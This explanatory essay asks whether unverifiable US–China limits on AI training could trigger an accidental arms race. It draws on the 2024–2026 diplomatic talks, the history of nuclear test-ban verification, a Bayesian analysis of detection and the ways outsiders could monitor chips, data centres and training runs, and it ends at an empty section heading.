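# Unverifiable Red Lines in US–China AI Arms Control and the Risk of an Accidental Arms Race

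## The argument and the agreements it concerns

Arms control agreements limit the weapons that rival states build, hold or use. States verify some of these agreements by inspecting factories and bases and others by satellite, while a few have had no real means of verification. Governments and researchers now ask whether such agreements could cover artificial intelligence, above all between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. If these two states promised each other never to build a certain kind of AI system, for instance, but neither could check whether the other was keeping the promise, that would be an unverifiable red line. One argument is that such a promise would be self-defeating, because each state would fear the worst about the other and start building in secret as a precaution, and the two would end up in an arms race that neither had wanted.

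The United States and China have no such agreement. The two governments have talked about AI on and off since 2024, and their leaders have made some statements about keeping humans in control of weapons. The argument is therefore a forecast about a hypothetical agreement, so evidence for or against it has to come from theory, older arms agreements and the little that Washington and Beijing have already said to each other.

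### Training runs, red lines and verification

An AI model like those behind chatbots is a very long list of numbers, and a training run is the computation that sets them. The developer starts from more or less arbitrary values, has the model predict pieces of text or attempt tasks, measures the error, and adjusts each number slightly to reduce it. The computers repeat these steps an enormous number of times, often for weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. The result is a file that its owner can easily copy and use to serve customers or an army. Running the model is a separate computation, called inference, that uses much the same kind of chip.

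A model acquires most of its abilities during training, so the training run is an obvious thing to limit. One proposed form of agreement, the compute threshold, would forbid runs that use more than a stated number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP. An agreement could also forbid runs with a particular purpose, such as producing a system that designs its own successors without human direction.

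A "red line" here means an act that the parties to an agreement have promised never to commit, not a threat to retaliate, as it often does in diplomacy. Under a treaty that allows each side a thousand missiles, a miscount of three changes little. But a single hidden run violates a ban on certain training runs, so verifiers have to establish that no such run happened anywhere.

Monitoring is collecting evidence about what another state is doing, whether by photographing its data centres from orbit, following its chip purchases or intercepting its messages. Verification is judging from that evidence whether the other state is keeping an agreement. A state can monitor well and still fail to verify. Suppose American analysts have found a Chinese data centre, know roughly how many chips it holds, and can see that it draws full power day and night. The chips might be training a forbidden model,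 training a permitted one, or answering questions from the public. If the evidence fits all three about equally well, the analysts can't tell whether China is keeping the agreement, however good their photographs. Because they can never be certain, someone also has to decide how confident they must be before reaching a judgment.

A red line is "unverifiable" here if the parties cannot check compliance confidently enough to act on the result, using the means they have or allow each other. An instrument that could settle the matter may be conceivable but not exist, or it may exist but one of the parties will not allow it.

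### The five premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. Two states promise each other not to carry out a certain kind of training run.
2. Neither can tell, from the evidence it is able to collect, whether the other is complying.
3. Neither will open its laboratories and data centres far enough for the other to check.
4. Falling behind a secret violator would cost so much that even a small doubt justifies a hedging programme, which is work begun in secret in case the other side is cheating.
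5. Each state reads signs of the other's hedging, or of its ordinary secrecy, as violation.

The conclusion is that both states build, each believing it is only responding to the other, and end up in a race neither wanted.

Premises 2 and 3 together make the promise unverifiable. Better sensors might overturn premise 2 but not premise 3, which concerns what a government will let a rival see. A government that has kept its promise can still refuse access. Donald Trump expressed this reluctance bluntly in September 2026, when he told reporters that he was "not looking to open it up" to China while the United States was ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He was talking about what to share with China, not about inspectors, but the same objection would presumably apply to giving inspectors access.

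The argument depends mostly on premise 4. A state need only believe that its rival might be cheating and that coming second would be ruinous. Political leaders do sometimes talk as if the stakes were that high. Trump said "Whoever wins SI wins" at a White House press conference on 20 November 2026 (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The remark is some evidence of how a president sees the contest, but poor evidence of what his government would do if it had signed a limit and thought there was a five per cent chance that the other side was cheating.

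A state can hedge without breaking the promise. It could stockpile chips, build a larger data centre than it currently needs, or have a team design a forbidden model without training it. From outside, however, such a state looks much like one that is about to cheat, and premise 5 depends on that resemblance. Without premise 5, two cautious governments might each maintain a modest hedge for years, at some expense but without a race. If the premise holds, each side treats the other's hedge as evidence for its suspicions and enlarges its own in response, until one decides that the promise has already failed and starts the forbidden training run.

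"Accidental" here means that each state would have preferred mutual restraint to a race. Such a race can happen without either state cheating. If one government had intended to break its word from the start, bad faith would explain the race without the argument's five premises.

This conclusion does not imply the stronger one, that the agreement leaves both states worse off than no agreement would have. Without an agreement the two would quite possibly race anyway, in the open, so a promise that collapses may only return them to where they started, perhaps after a useful delay. The stronger claim requires the agreement itself to do some damage. It might drive work that companies now announce publicly into secret facilities, or add accusations of treachery to an already bad rivalry. These claims need evidence beyond the five premises, so someone could accept all five and still think the agreement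 worth signing.

### The US–China record, 2024 to 2026

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and the meeting went poorly. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the American policy analysts MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame mismatched delegations. The US sent technical experts to discuss military applications, China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted to politics and trade.

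In November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed on a sentence affirming the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". MacCarthy and Schonander stress that this was not a formal agreement and that neither side made its restraint depend on the other's. In their account, each side thought the policy sensible for its own reasons, and the diplomats negotiated only when and where to say so.

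Talks on AI between the US and China came up again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The push for new talks had come in April, when the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software and that it would not release the model to the public. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described something narrower, a protocol on best practices to keep AI models out of the hands of non-state actors.

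The summit's main phrase was loose in the same way. In *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), the White House announced a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", and Beijing used much the same words. Liu (2026) compared the two governments' accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and concluded that they meant different things by the phrase, which Liu called a "mutually useful ambiguity". Such ambiguity does little harm in a communiqué but would be harmful in a red line, because each state could keep the promise as it understood it and still look to the other like a violator.

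China and the US held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, during the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations, China's Commerce Ministry announced on 24 September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi met Trump at the White House the same day. In the official Chinese account, *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* ("Xi Jinping holds talks with US President Trump"), written by 李 and 颜 (2026) for the state news agency Xinhua, Xi proposes further exchanges on the risks and benefits of AI and asks that humans keep control of the technology, and Trump agrees that the dialogue should continue.

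Late on 25 September the White House published its own list of results. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the list included a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet again by November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed both as part of an eight-point consensus, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

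Neither government has said which incidents would call for a message. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that one likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. He added that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report such events, and then a common threshold for notifying each other. Even a well-designed channel carries only what the sender chooses to send. A government that had secretly trained a forbidden model would be unlikely to report it, so the absence of a message would not show whether a government was complying. The channel might help with premise 5, because a government that can ask about a strange event and get a quick answer has less reason to assume the worst, though an answer from a rival it already suspects may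 not reassure it much.

Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides would continue the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi were to meet around a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. He aimed to share methods of testing advanced models and set up the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later the session had not yet taken place, and the public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

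It is unclear whether the session then took place. Xinhua's report of the leaders' meeting on 19 November, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump") (杨 and 王, 2026), does not mention it. KJZZ's review of the whole trip, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), does not mention it either, and found mostly agreements to keep talking.

### Human control of military AI

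The Shenzhen meeting produced one apparent commitment, which only the US side has described. On 20 November Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Trump announced "joint guardrails" the same day but gave no details. He had already told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least minimal safeguards and, when asked what "minimal" meant, replied that they had not gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*, which relayed a Reuters report.

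VOA found that no written statement from the talks contains the understanding. The closest is Xi's statement, in the Chinese report, that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and make sure that it always remains under human control. The statement is general and does not mention military decisions, and 杨 and 王 do not present it as something the two men agreed. The only joint undertaking they report is to draft an action plan for "strategic stability". Bessent may well have summarized the conversation fairly, but it is hard to hold one party to a promise known only from the other's television interview.

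Its scope is uncertain too. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent refers to "any military decisions" at one point and a "major military operation" at another. These would be two different red lines, since a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles without waiting for an order would break the first but probably not the second. Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

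None of these statements and arrangements, from Geneva to Shenzhen, limits AI training or requires American or Chinese laboratories to report training runs to the other country. Trump said after the September summit that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Analysts disagree about whether the dialogue should ever aim for limits on training. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear.

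The two statements on human control are nonetheless the closest existing example of a red line that neither side can inspect. Whether a person or a program takes the last step in a chain of command depends on software and procedures inside a military headquarters, which satellites cannot photograph and no general staff would show to a rival. Premises 2 and 3 therefore seem to hold. The 2024 nuclear statement is a weak test of the other premises because, if MacCarthy and Schonander are right, each state would keep humans in charge of its nuclear weapons whatever the other did. A secret violator would gain little that the other side wanted, so premise 4 would not apply and the absence of a race since then would be unsurprising.

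The temptation to take humans out of the loop is greater in conventional forces. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries. A commander who suspects that the other side has removed humans from its decisions has a reason to do the same. There are already ambiguous signs. Frudd notes that on 30 September the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. The command would be consistent with what Bessent described as long as people approve its major operations, but a Chinese observer would have to trust that they do.

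## How much detection is enough: the nuclear test-ban disputes

Premise 2, that neither state can tell whether the other is complying, does not specify how much evidence would be enough. Some of the longest disputes over that question have been about nuclear testing. A single hidden explosion violates a test ban, just as a single hidden training run would violate a ban on training.

Four things determine how far monitoring can support such a ban. The first is the probability of detection, which is the chance that monitoring raises an alarm when the other side cheats. The second is the false-alarm rate, the chance that it raises one when the other side complies. The third is the size of violation that matters, since a state can tolerate missing violations too small to change anything. The fourth is whether the alarm comes early enough for the state to respond. In *Why Arms Control?*, the former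 White House adviser Wolfsthal (2020) argues that good agreements assume the partner may cheat, and he credits timely detection with helping to keep Russia from gaining a clear military advantage through its violations.

A forbidden training run may leave less time than that. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on the lessons of arms control history for AI, Daley (2026) points out that an alarm raised after someone has trained and copied the model comes too late to be a warning.

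### What an alarm or a silence is worth

Suppose American officials put the chance that China is breaking a ban this year at 10 per cent. Their monitoring catches cheating in half the years when it occurs, and it gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of the years when China complies. Over 1,000 such years, China would cheat in 100, and the monitors would catch it in 50 of those. It would comply in the other 900, and the monitors would raise 45 false alarms. So 50 of the 95 alarms would be genuine, and an alarm should raise the officials' estimate from 10 per cent to about 53 per cent. The 905 years without an alarm would include 50 in which China cheated, so a year without an alarm should lower their estimate to about 5.5 per cent.

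If the monitoring catches cheating only one time in ten, neither an alarm nor a quiet year tells the officials much.

| | Monitoring catches half of cheating | Monitoring catches a tenth of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion at the start of the year | 10% | 10% |
| After a year without an alarm | about 5.5% | about 9.5% |
| After an alarm | about 53% | about 18% |

These figures follow from Bayes' theorem, which is simplest to use with odds, here the chance that China is cheating divided by the chance that it is not. If *d* is the probability of detection and *f* the false-alarm rate, an alarm multiplies the odds by *d*/*f*, and the absence of an alarm multiplies them by (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*). An alarm therefore multiplies the odds by 10 under the stronger system and by 2 under the weaker one. The absence of an alarm multiplies them by about 0.53 under the stronger system and 0.95 under the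 weaker one, so it is reassuring only if the monitors would probably have noticed cheating.

Several years without a detected violation are better evidence of compliance than one, but perhaps not as strong as one would hope. After five such years, the estimated probability of cheating falls below half a per cent under the stronger system, but only to about 8 per cent under the weaker. This calculation assumes that a cheater cheats every year and that each year brings an independent chance of detection. But a state may need to cheat only once, and one that has found a way to hide a violation can probably hide the next in the same way.

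Officials can catch more cheating by treating fainter signals as alarms, but they will also accuse compliant states more often. Suppose this raises the detection rate to 80 per cent and the false-alarm rate to 30 per cent. A year without an alarm now lowers the estimated probability of cheating to about 3 per cent, which is a real gain, but an alarm raises it only to about 23 per cent. A rival that complies every year will still set off an alarm roughly every third year. Inspectors could clear up most of these alarms by visiting the site, but without inspections the alarms accumulate as grievances.

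No formula determines how low suspicion has to fall. After a quiet year under the first system, a government that can tolerate a 6 per cent chance of cheating would be content, but one that would start a hedging programme at 5 per cent would do so on the same evidence.

### Three inspections or seven

In the autumn of 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing for the first time while their diplomats negotiated a treaty in Geneva. The pause had no signed agreement and no inspectors, and each country relied on its own instruments to watch the others. At the end of 1959 President Dwight Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. The Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would test again and exploded a bomb on 1 September. It conducted dozens more tests that autumn, including the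 largest nuclear explosion in history, at about 50 megatons. The United States resumed underground testing two weeks after the first Soviet blast.

This history only partly fits the argument about AI. The Soviet Union must have prepared such a large series of tests for months while the moratorium still held, and it kept the preparations secret, much as a hedging state would. But it resumed testing openly, during a crisis over Berlin, so the moratorium did not end because one side misread an ambiguous tremor. The episode did change what Washington would accept, and President John F. Kennedy said in March 1962 that the United States would never again offer an uninspected moratorium.

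By early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were, on paper, close to a complete test ban. They needed on-site inspections because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had proposed three inspections a year, and the United States was asking for seven. Daley stresses that no technical expert had produced either number. Each government had judged how much uncertainty it could accept, and the Soviet side also had to weigh the risk that inspectors would spy. The two sides also disagreed over inspection procedures and the treaty's wording.

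A rough calculation shows that the science could have done little to settle how many inspections were enough. Suppose that Soviet territory produced 100 unexplained tremors a year and that one of them was a test. Three random inspections would have a 3 per cent chance of finding it, and seven would have a 7 per cent chance. Inspectors would do better if other intelligence helped them choose where to go, and a cheater might hold back because it could not predict which tremors they would inspect. People could therefore accept three inspections or think even seven too few, depending on how much they trusted intelligence and deterrence.

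The negotiators could not agree on inspections and settled for a partial ban. The treaty they signed later in 1963 prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could monitor from outside the other's territory. It left out underground tests, the only category that called for inspectors. The superpowers then moved their testing underground and continued for decades. A weakly verified ban on all tests might have prevented some of those explosions, or it might have collapsed as the moratorium had, and nobody can now say which was more likely.

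### Muffled explosions

One method of evasion, called decoupling, dominated the argument about underground tests. In an ordinary underground test, the bomb sits in close contact with the rock, and much of the shock wave passes into the ground. In a decoupled test, the bomb explodes inside a large chamber and produces a far weaker signal. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026) compares this to the way a stealth aircraft looks smaller on radar.

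Decoupling does muffle a blast, but how much depends on the site. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies in which the strongest decoupling on record, in a salt dome, reduced the signal by a factor of 70. The study's estimate for rock was a factor of 20 to 40. The present international network can identify tests of about 500 tonnes of TNT equivalent or more anywhere on Earth. If a tester could achieve a factor of 70, a blast of 35,000 tonnes, more than twice the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, might look like one of 500 tonnes. At a factor of 20, the figure drops to 10,000 tonnes, which is still a serious weapon. The tester would also have to dig a huge cavity and keep radioactive gas from escaping, without anyone noticing.

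Opponents of a complete ban could choose the assumptions most favourable to a cheater and reject the ban if any chance of cheating remained. Supporters could emphasise how difficult the evasion would be and the consequences for a state of being caught. Daley argues that both sides had technical claims to make, but that neither side's preferred standard followed from the science.

He takes this from the political scientist Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification. As he summarises it, she argues that monitoring capability does not determine what counts as adequate verification. Experts can measure instruments' detection limits and false-alarm rates, which narrows the range of reasonable positions. Politicians then decide how much of the remaining risk to accept, and some use real uncertainty to defeat an agreement they oppose for other reasons. They are hard to distinguish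 from politicians who are sincerely worried, since both ask for more inspections.

Under this thesis, a system that catches half of all cheating is still better than one that catches a tenth, whatever anyone thinks of the treaty. But a rule can become verifiable, or stop being so, without any change in the instruments. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, was stuck in the Senate during the Reagan years amid arguments over Soviet cheating, as the analyst Michael Krepon recalls in *The return of nuclear testing?*, a collection of articles from Arms Control Wonk. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists each measured an explosion at the other's test site, and two years later both states ratified the treaty. Better access helped, but so did a much better relationship between Washington and Moscow.

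Scientists can sometimes narrow the dispute before politicians are ready to settle it. The Group of Scientific Experts, an international body, spent two decades developing and trying out methods that negotiators later built into a complete test ban. Daley offers it as a model for AI but cautions that AI cannot wait two decades. For a compute threshold, experts would have to settle how large a hidden training run monitors must catch, how often and how quickly they must catch it, and what they can see of a data centre from outside.

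### A ban with a network but no inspectors

President Bill Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size, but it has never entered into force because all 44 states on a list of countries with nuclear weapons or nuclear potential must ratify it first. In November 2026, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that 35 had done so. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American position.

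More than 90 per cent of the treaty's 337 planned monitoring facilities are nevertheless running. They record tremors in the ground and sound in the air and the oceans, and sample the air for radioactive traces. Robert Floyd, head of the CTBTO, the treaty's organisation in Vienna, told Kommersant that the designers had aimed to detect explosions of 1,000 tonnes and that the threshold had since fallen to 500. He expects it to fall further, but it will never get close to zero. The stations register events far smaller than 500 tonnes. Floyd (2026) told the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, that the difficulty was identifying their cause (*Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*).

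The negotiators foresaw this gap, so the treaty also provides for confidence-building measures, consultations to clear up suspicious events, and on-site inspections. None of these formally takes effect until the treaty does. Until then, experts can only practise inspections, as some 250 from more than 60 countries did in Namibia in November 2026, with planted evidence and one team playing the suspected state. The network can detect a suspicious event, but the CTBTO cannot yet send anyone to find out what caused it.

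Whether 500 tonnes is low enough depends on what a cheater could learn below it. According to the National Academies study, tests under 100 tonnes could help with safety and with developing simple low-yield bombs. Between 100 and 1,000 tonnes, a state could pursue better implosion designs, in which explosives squeeze the nuclear material until it detonates. Governments can therefore disagree about whether the network is adequate, depending on how dangerous they consider these improvements. At known test sites, the monitors may detect explosions well below the global figure, because they can compare a new signal with recordings of old explosions. Liang cites a 2020 estimate that such comparisons might reveal underground blasts of a few tons or less.

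### The tremor of 22 June 2020

These limits are now central to a dispute between the United States and China. In August 2019 the US State Department reported that China "probably" carried out several weapon-related tests or experiments the year before, but did not accuse it of breaking the treaty. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons, and had used decoupling to conceal its activities. Liang describes this as the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory.

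DiNanno's colleague Christopher Yeaw presented evidence on 17 February. A seismic station in Kazakhstan had picked up a magnitude 2.75 tremor from around China's Lop Nur test site, some 450 miles away. Yeaw saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion", according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

The CTBTO (2026) confirmed the same day that its network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart. Its coordinates for them are roughly 60 kilometres apart, though nobody can locate such faint events precisely. Both were far below 500 tonnes, and Floyd said that these data alone could not establish the cause with confidence. NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors for nuclear tests, also found a small signal and noted that its compressional waves were strong relative to its shear waves. Explosions tend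 to produce that pattern because they push outwards in every direction, whereas in an earthquake rock slides past rock. But natural earthquakes can produce it too, especially when analysts have only one good station to go by, and NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

Yeaw and the Norwegians mostly disagree about the false-alarm rate, which is how often small earthquakes near Lop Nur would produce a signal like this one in Kazakhstan. The lower that rate, the stronger the evidence of an explosion. Even if there was an explosion, it may not have been nuclear, since conventional explosives also shake the ground. Yeaw may have intelligence that settles the matter, but nobody outside the US government can weigh unpublished evidence. The Polish Institute of International Affairs, or PISM (2026), thinks the underlying intelligence is probably solid, because it dates from the Biden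 administration and members of Congress with access to it have not disputed it. Those seem fairly weak reasons for confidence, though they do count against the idea that Trump's officials invented the charge.

China's defence relied on the lack of any detected test. Its foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless", and the ministry's *Ambassador Li Song Firmly Refutes U.S. Accusation* (2026) cites Floyd in support. The CTBTO had said earlier in February that it had seen no seismic evidence of a test. Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control expert, had searched the public data and also found none, according to NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026). But a network that can identify only tests of 500 tonnes or more would probably miss a much smaller one, so the lack of a detection does little to clear China. *An example of regional seismicity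 recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) lists three possible explanations: the event was too small for the network, the analysts missed it, or nothing happened.

The ban's scope is also in some doubt. Liang writes that the negotiators all understood it to prohibit any explosion with a supercritical chain reaction, meaning one that sustains itself and grows. Lewis points out that the treaty does not define an explosion, and he thinks China and Russia may believe it permits very small chain reactions. If so, both governments could be sincere in claiming to comply, and even a perfect seismometer would not settle the dispute.

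PISM considers the dispute hard to resolve in either government's favour because years have passed and no inspection took place. An earlier inspection might have revealed more. The German institute SWP also finds the seismic evidence inconclusive. Its *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* nevertheless urges Berlin to take the possibility of a violation seriously, because China has offered no convincing alternative explanation and has ignored calls for more openness. This is a reasonable response to a state that refuses to answer questions, but it treats secrecy as evidence of guilt, and a state may have other reasons to keep its test site secret.

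### Testing "on an equal basis"

The American threat to resume nuclear testing came before the published evidence. On 30 October 2025 Trump said that the United States would test its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, and he accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny. It was unclear what he had ordered, because he had given the job to the Department of War, which does not test nuclear weapons, and some people thought he meant missile tests, as Lewis and Stein (2025) noted in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*. A year later the US government had still not clearly said whether it would resume nuclear explosions, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*.

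Each government has an account of this sequence in which it is only responding. In the American account, China cheated below the threshold and the United States must not be the only one that abstains. In the Chinese account, Washington wants to test and has made up a pretext. DiNanno brought up the president's announcement just before describing the alleged Chinese tests, which is consistent with either account. Russian officials have said that Russia will test if the United States does.

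Officials and experts outside these governments mostly expect that if one state resumed nuclear testing, others would follow. Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned that any resumption could set off reciprocal tests and an arms race. The American specialists whom Losey (2025) consulted in *Experts* also expected other states to follow. They thought this would hurt the United States by giving its rivals a chance to catch up in nuclear knowledge.

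In practice, Washington has so far responded by trying to improve detection. On 30 September 2026 the NNSA set off a large charge of chemical explosives in a tunnel at its Nevada site to study the signals that a decoupled test gives off. If the work succeeds, it will raise the probability of detecting a test, so a lack of detections will be stronger evidence that no test took place. This work is cheaper and less threatening than a new series of weapon tests, although a big underground blast at an old nuclear test site could alarm anyone who had not read the announcement. In that announcement, the NNSA also repeated that the United States had "determined" that China tested in June 2020, a much firmer claim than the public evidence supports.

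No nuclear power had openly resumed explosive testing by November 2026, so suspicion had not yet produced the race that Nakamitsu fears. One likely reason is that the stakes are modest. The United States can check its weapons with supercomputers and with experiments that stop short of a chain reaction, and a secret test of a few tons would not give China a decisive lead. Under Premise 4, the stakes in AI are much higher, so the restraint shown over small nuclear tests may not carry over. That restraint is not guaranteed to last either. Panamericana's *Rusia lanza advertencia sobre el reinicio de pruebas nucleares* quotes Mikhail Ulyanov, a Russian envoy in Vienna, as saying that it would be "too optimistic" to rule out renewed testing. In Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), issued in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin promise a dialogue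 on reducing nuclear risks but do not mention tests.

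## What outsiders can see of a training run

Unlike an underground nuclear test, a training run produces no seismic waves that other countries can detect, so outsiders have to look for the things a run needs: chips, buildings, electricity, cooling, network links and skilled staff. How much these reveal depends mostly on the size of the run.

### Two runs compared

Researchers often measure computing capacity in H100s, AI chips that Nvidia introduced in 2022. An H100 can do just under 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in training. Chips are idle for much of a run until data arrives or other chips finish, so it is reasonable to assume that they average 40 per cent of their peak speed, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

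At that speed, 1,000 chips would finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 29 days. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban any run above this size. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the scale of the largest known runs of 2025, would take 100,000 chips about 145 days.

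The chip figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. An H100 running at half its peak speed in a less precise 8-bit format would do about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, and the smaller run would take 12 days. The larger run would still be 500 times as large.

The table below combines this arithmetic with estimates of power use and outward appearance from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

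| H100s | Power | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Appearance from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 289 days | about 400 years | can fit in a 12-metre container |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | about 40 years | cooling like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | about 4 years | large chiller plant or cooling towers |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 145 days | a major industrial site |

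The larger run uses about 350 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and its chips alone cost about $3 billion at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give ($500,000 for 16 H100s). The chips for the smaller run cost about $30 million, and the building that holds them looks ordinary. A company that already had 100,000 chips could do the smaller run overnight, between other jobs.

### Chips, buildings, power and people

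Chips are the easiest of these things to follow because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced chips, three firms make the special memory they need, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. An outsider can therefore estimate how many chips exist and who bought them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI, which found 20.2 million AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China and the rest to a mix of small and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that more work would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for, ten times as many as the larger run would need.

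Outsiders may know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch had identified the buildings for only 15 per cent of the chips, though it was looking only for large sites. China also makes its own AI chips, which foreign sales records don't cover.

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. An image classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most sites of 10,000 chips or more. They acknowledge that this figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. The figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide sites. If a state is trying to, they cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. A secret site of 10,000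 chips could do the smaller run in three days but would need four years for the larger one.

Data centres draw a high, steady load day and night, and nearly all of that electricity turns into heat. But smelters, paper mills and chip factories also draw power around the clock, and US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some with a capacity of up to 500 megawatts. A load of 1 megawatt hardly stands out, because somewhere between 1,300 and 30,000 data centres worldwide are at least that large, before counting other kinds of building. The best evidence is in electricity companies' records, which a rival cannot normally read.

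Network traffic is a weaker clue. The chips in a training run exchange results constantly, but most of that traffic stays inside the building. An intelligence agency might notice a site with busy chips and little external traffic, which would suggest the site was not serving a public chatbot. It could still be running climate models or doing permitted research. Heavy traffic between two data centres might mean they were training one model together, or a company was backing up its files.

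Staff are more informative because they know what a run is for. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the most advanced research, which is few enough for intelligence services to follow many of them. Small projects, however, employ fewer people who might talk. Publications, or a lack of them, can also be informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. A similar silence in AI would be weaker evidence, because companies already keep much of their research secret for commercial reasons.

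Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips over searching for buildings, because the chip supply chain is narrow and secret data centres may be hard to find. Developers are also getting better at training one model across several sites, which makes any single building less informative.

### From the building to the workload

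American analysts could have a complete list of China's data centres and still not know what the chips in them were computing. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a state has enriched its uranium, and weapons need far higher enrichment than power stations do. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that computations leave no physical trace of this kind. An inspector who visited a data centre the day after a forbidden run would see the same chips as the day before.

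The list would still set an upper limit on what China could have done. If a state owned too few chips for a forbidden run, its rival could be confident of compliance without knowing what the chips were used for. But the US and China already own enough chips to break any of the limits in the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, so verification depends on how they use them. The highest of those limits is 10²⁷ FLOP. China could complete a run of that size in less than a month if the 1.1 million chips that Epoch attributes to it each matched an H100 and it could use them together.

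Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse describe a related problem with timing. Nuclear inspectors plan their visits around a state's "breakout time", an estimate of how long it would need to make enough material for one bomb. Nobody can reliably estimate a breakout time for AI, because researchers do not know in advance how much computation a dangerous ability will require.

### Why a compute threshold ages

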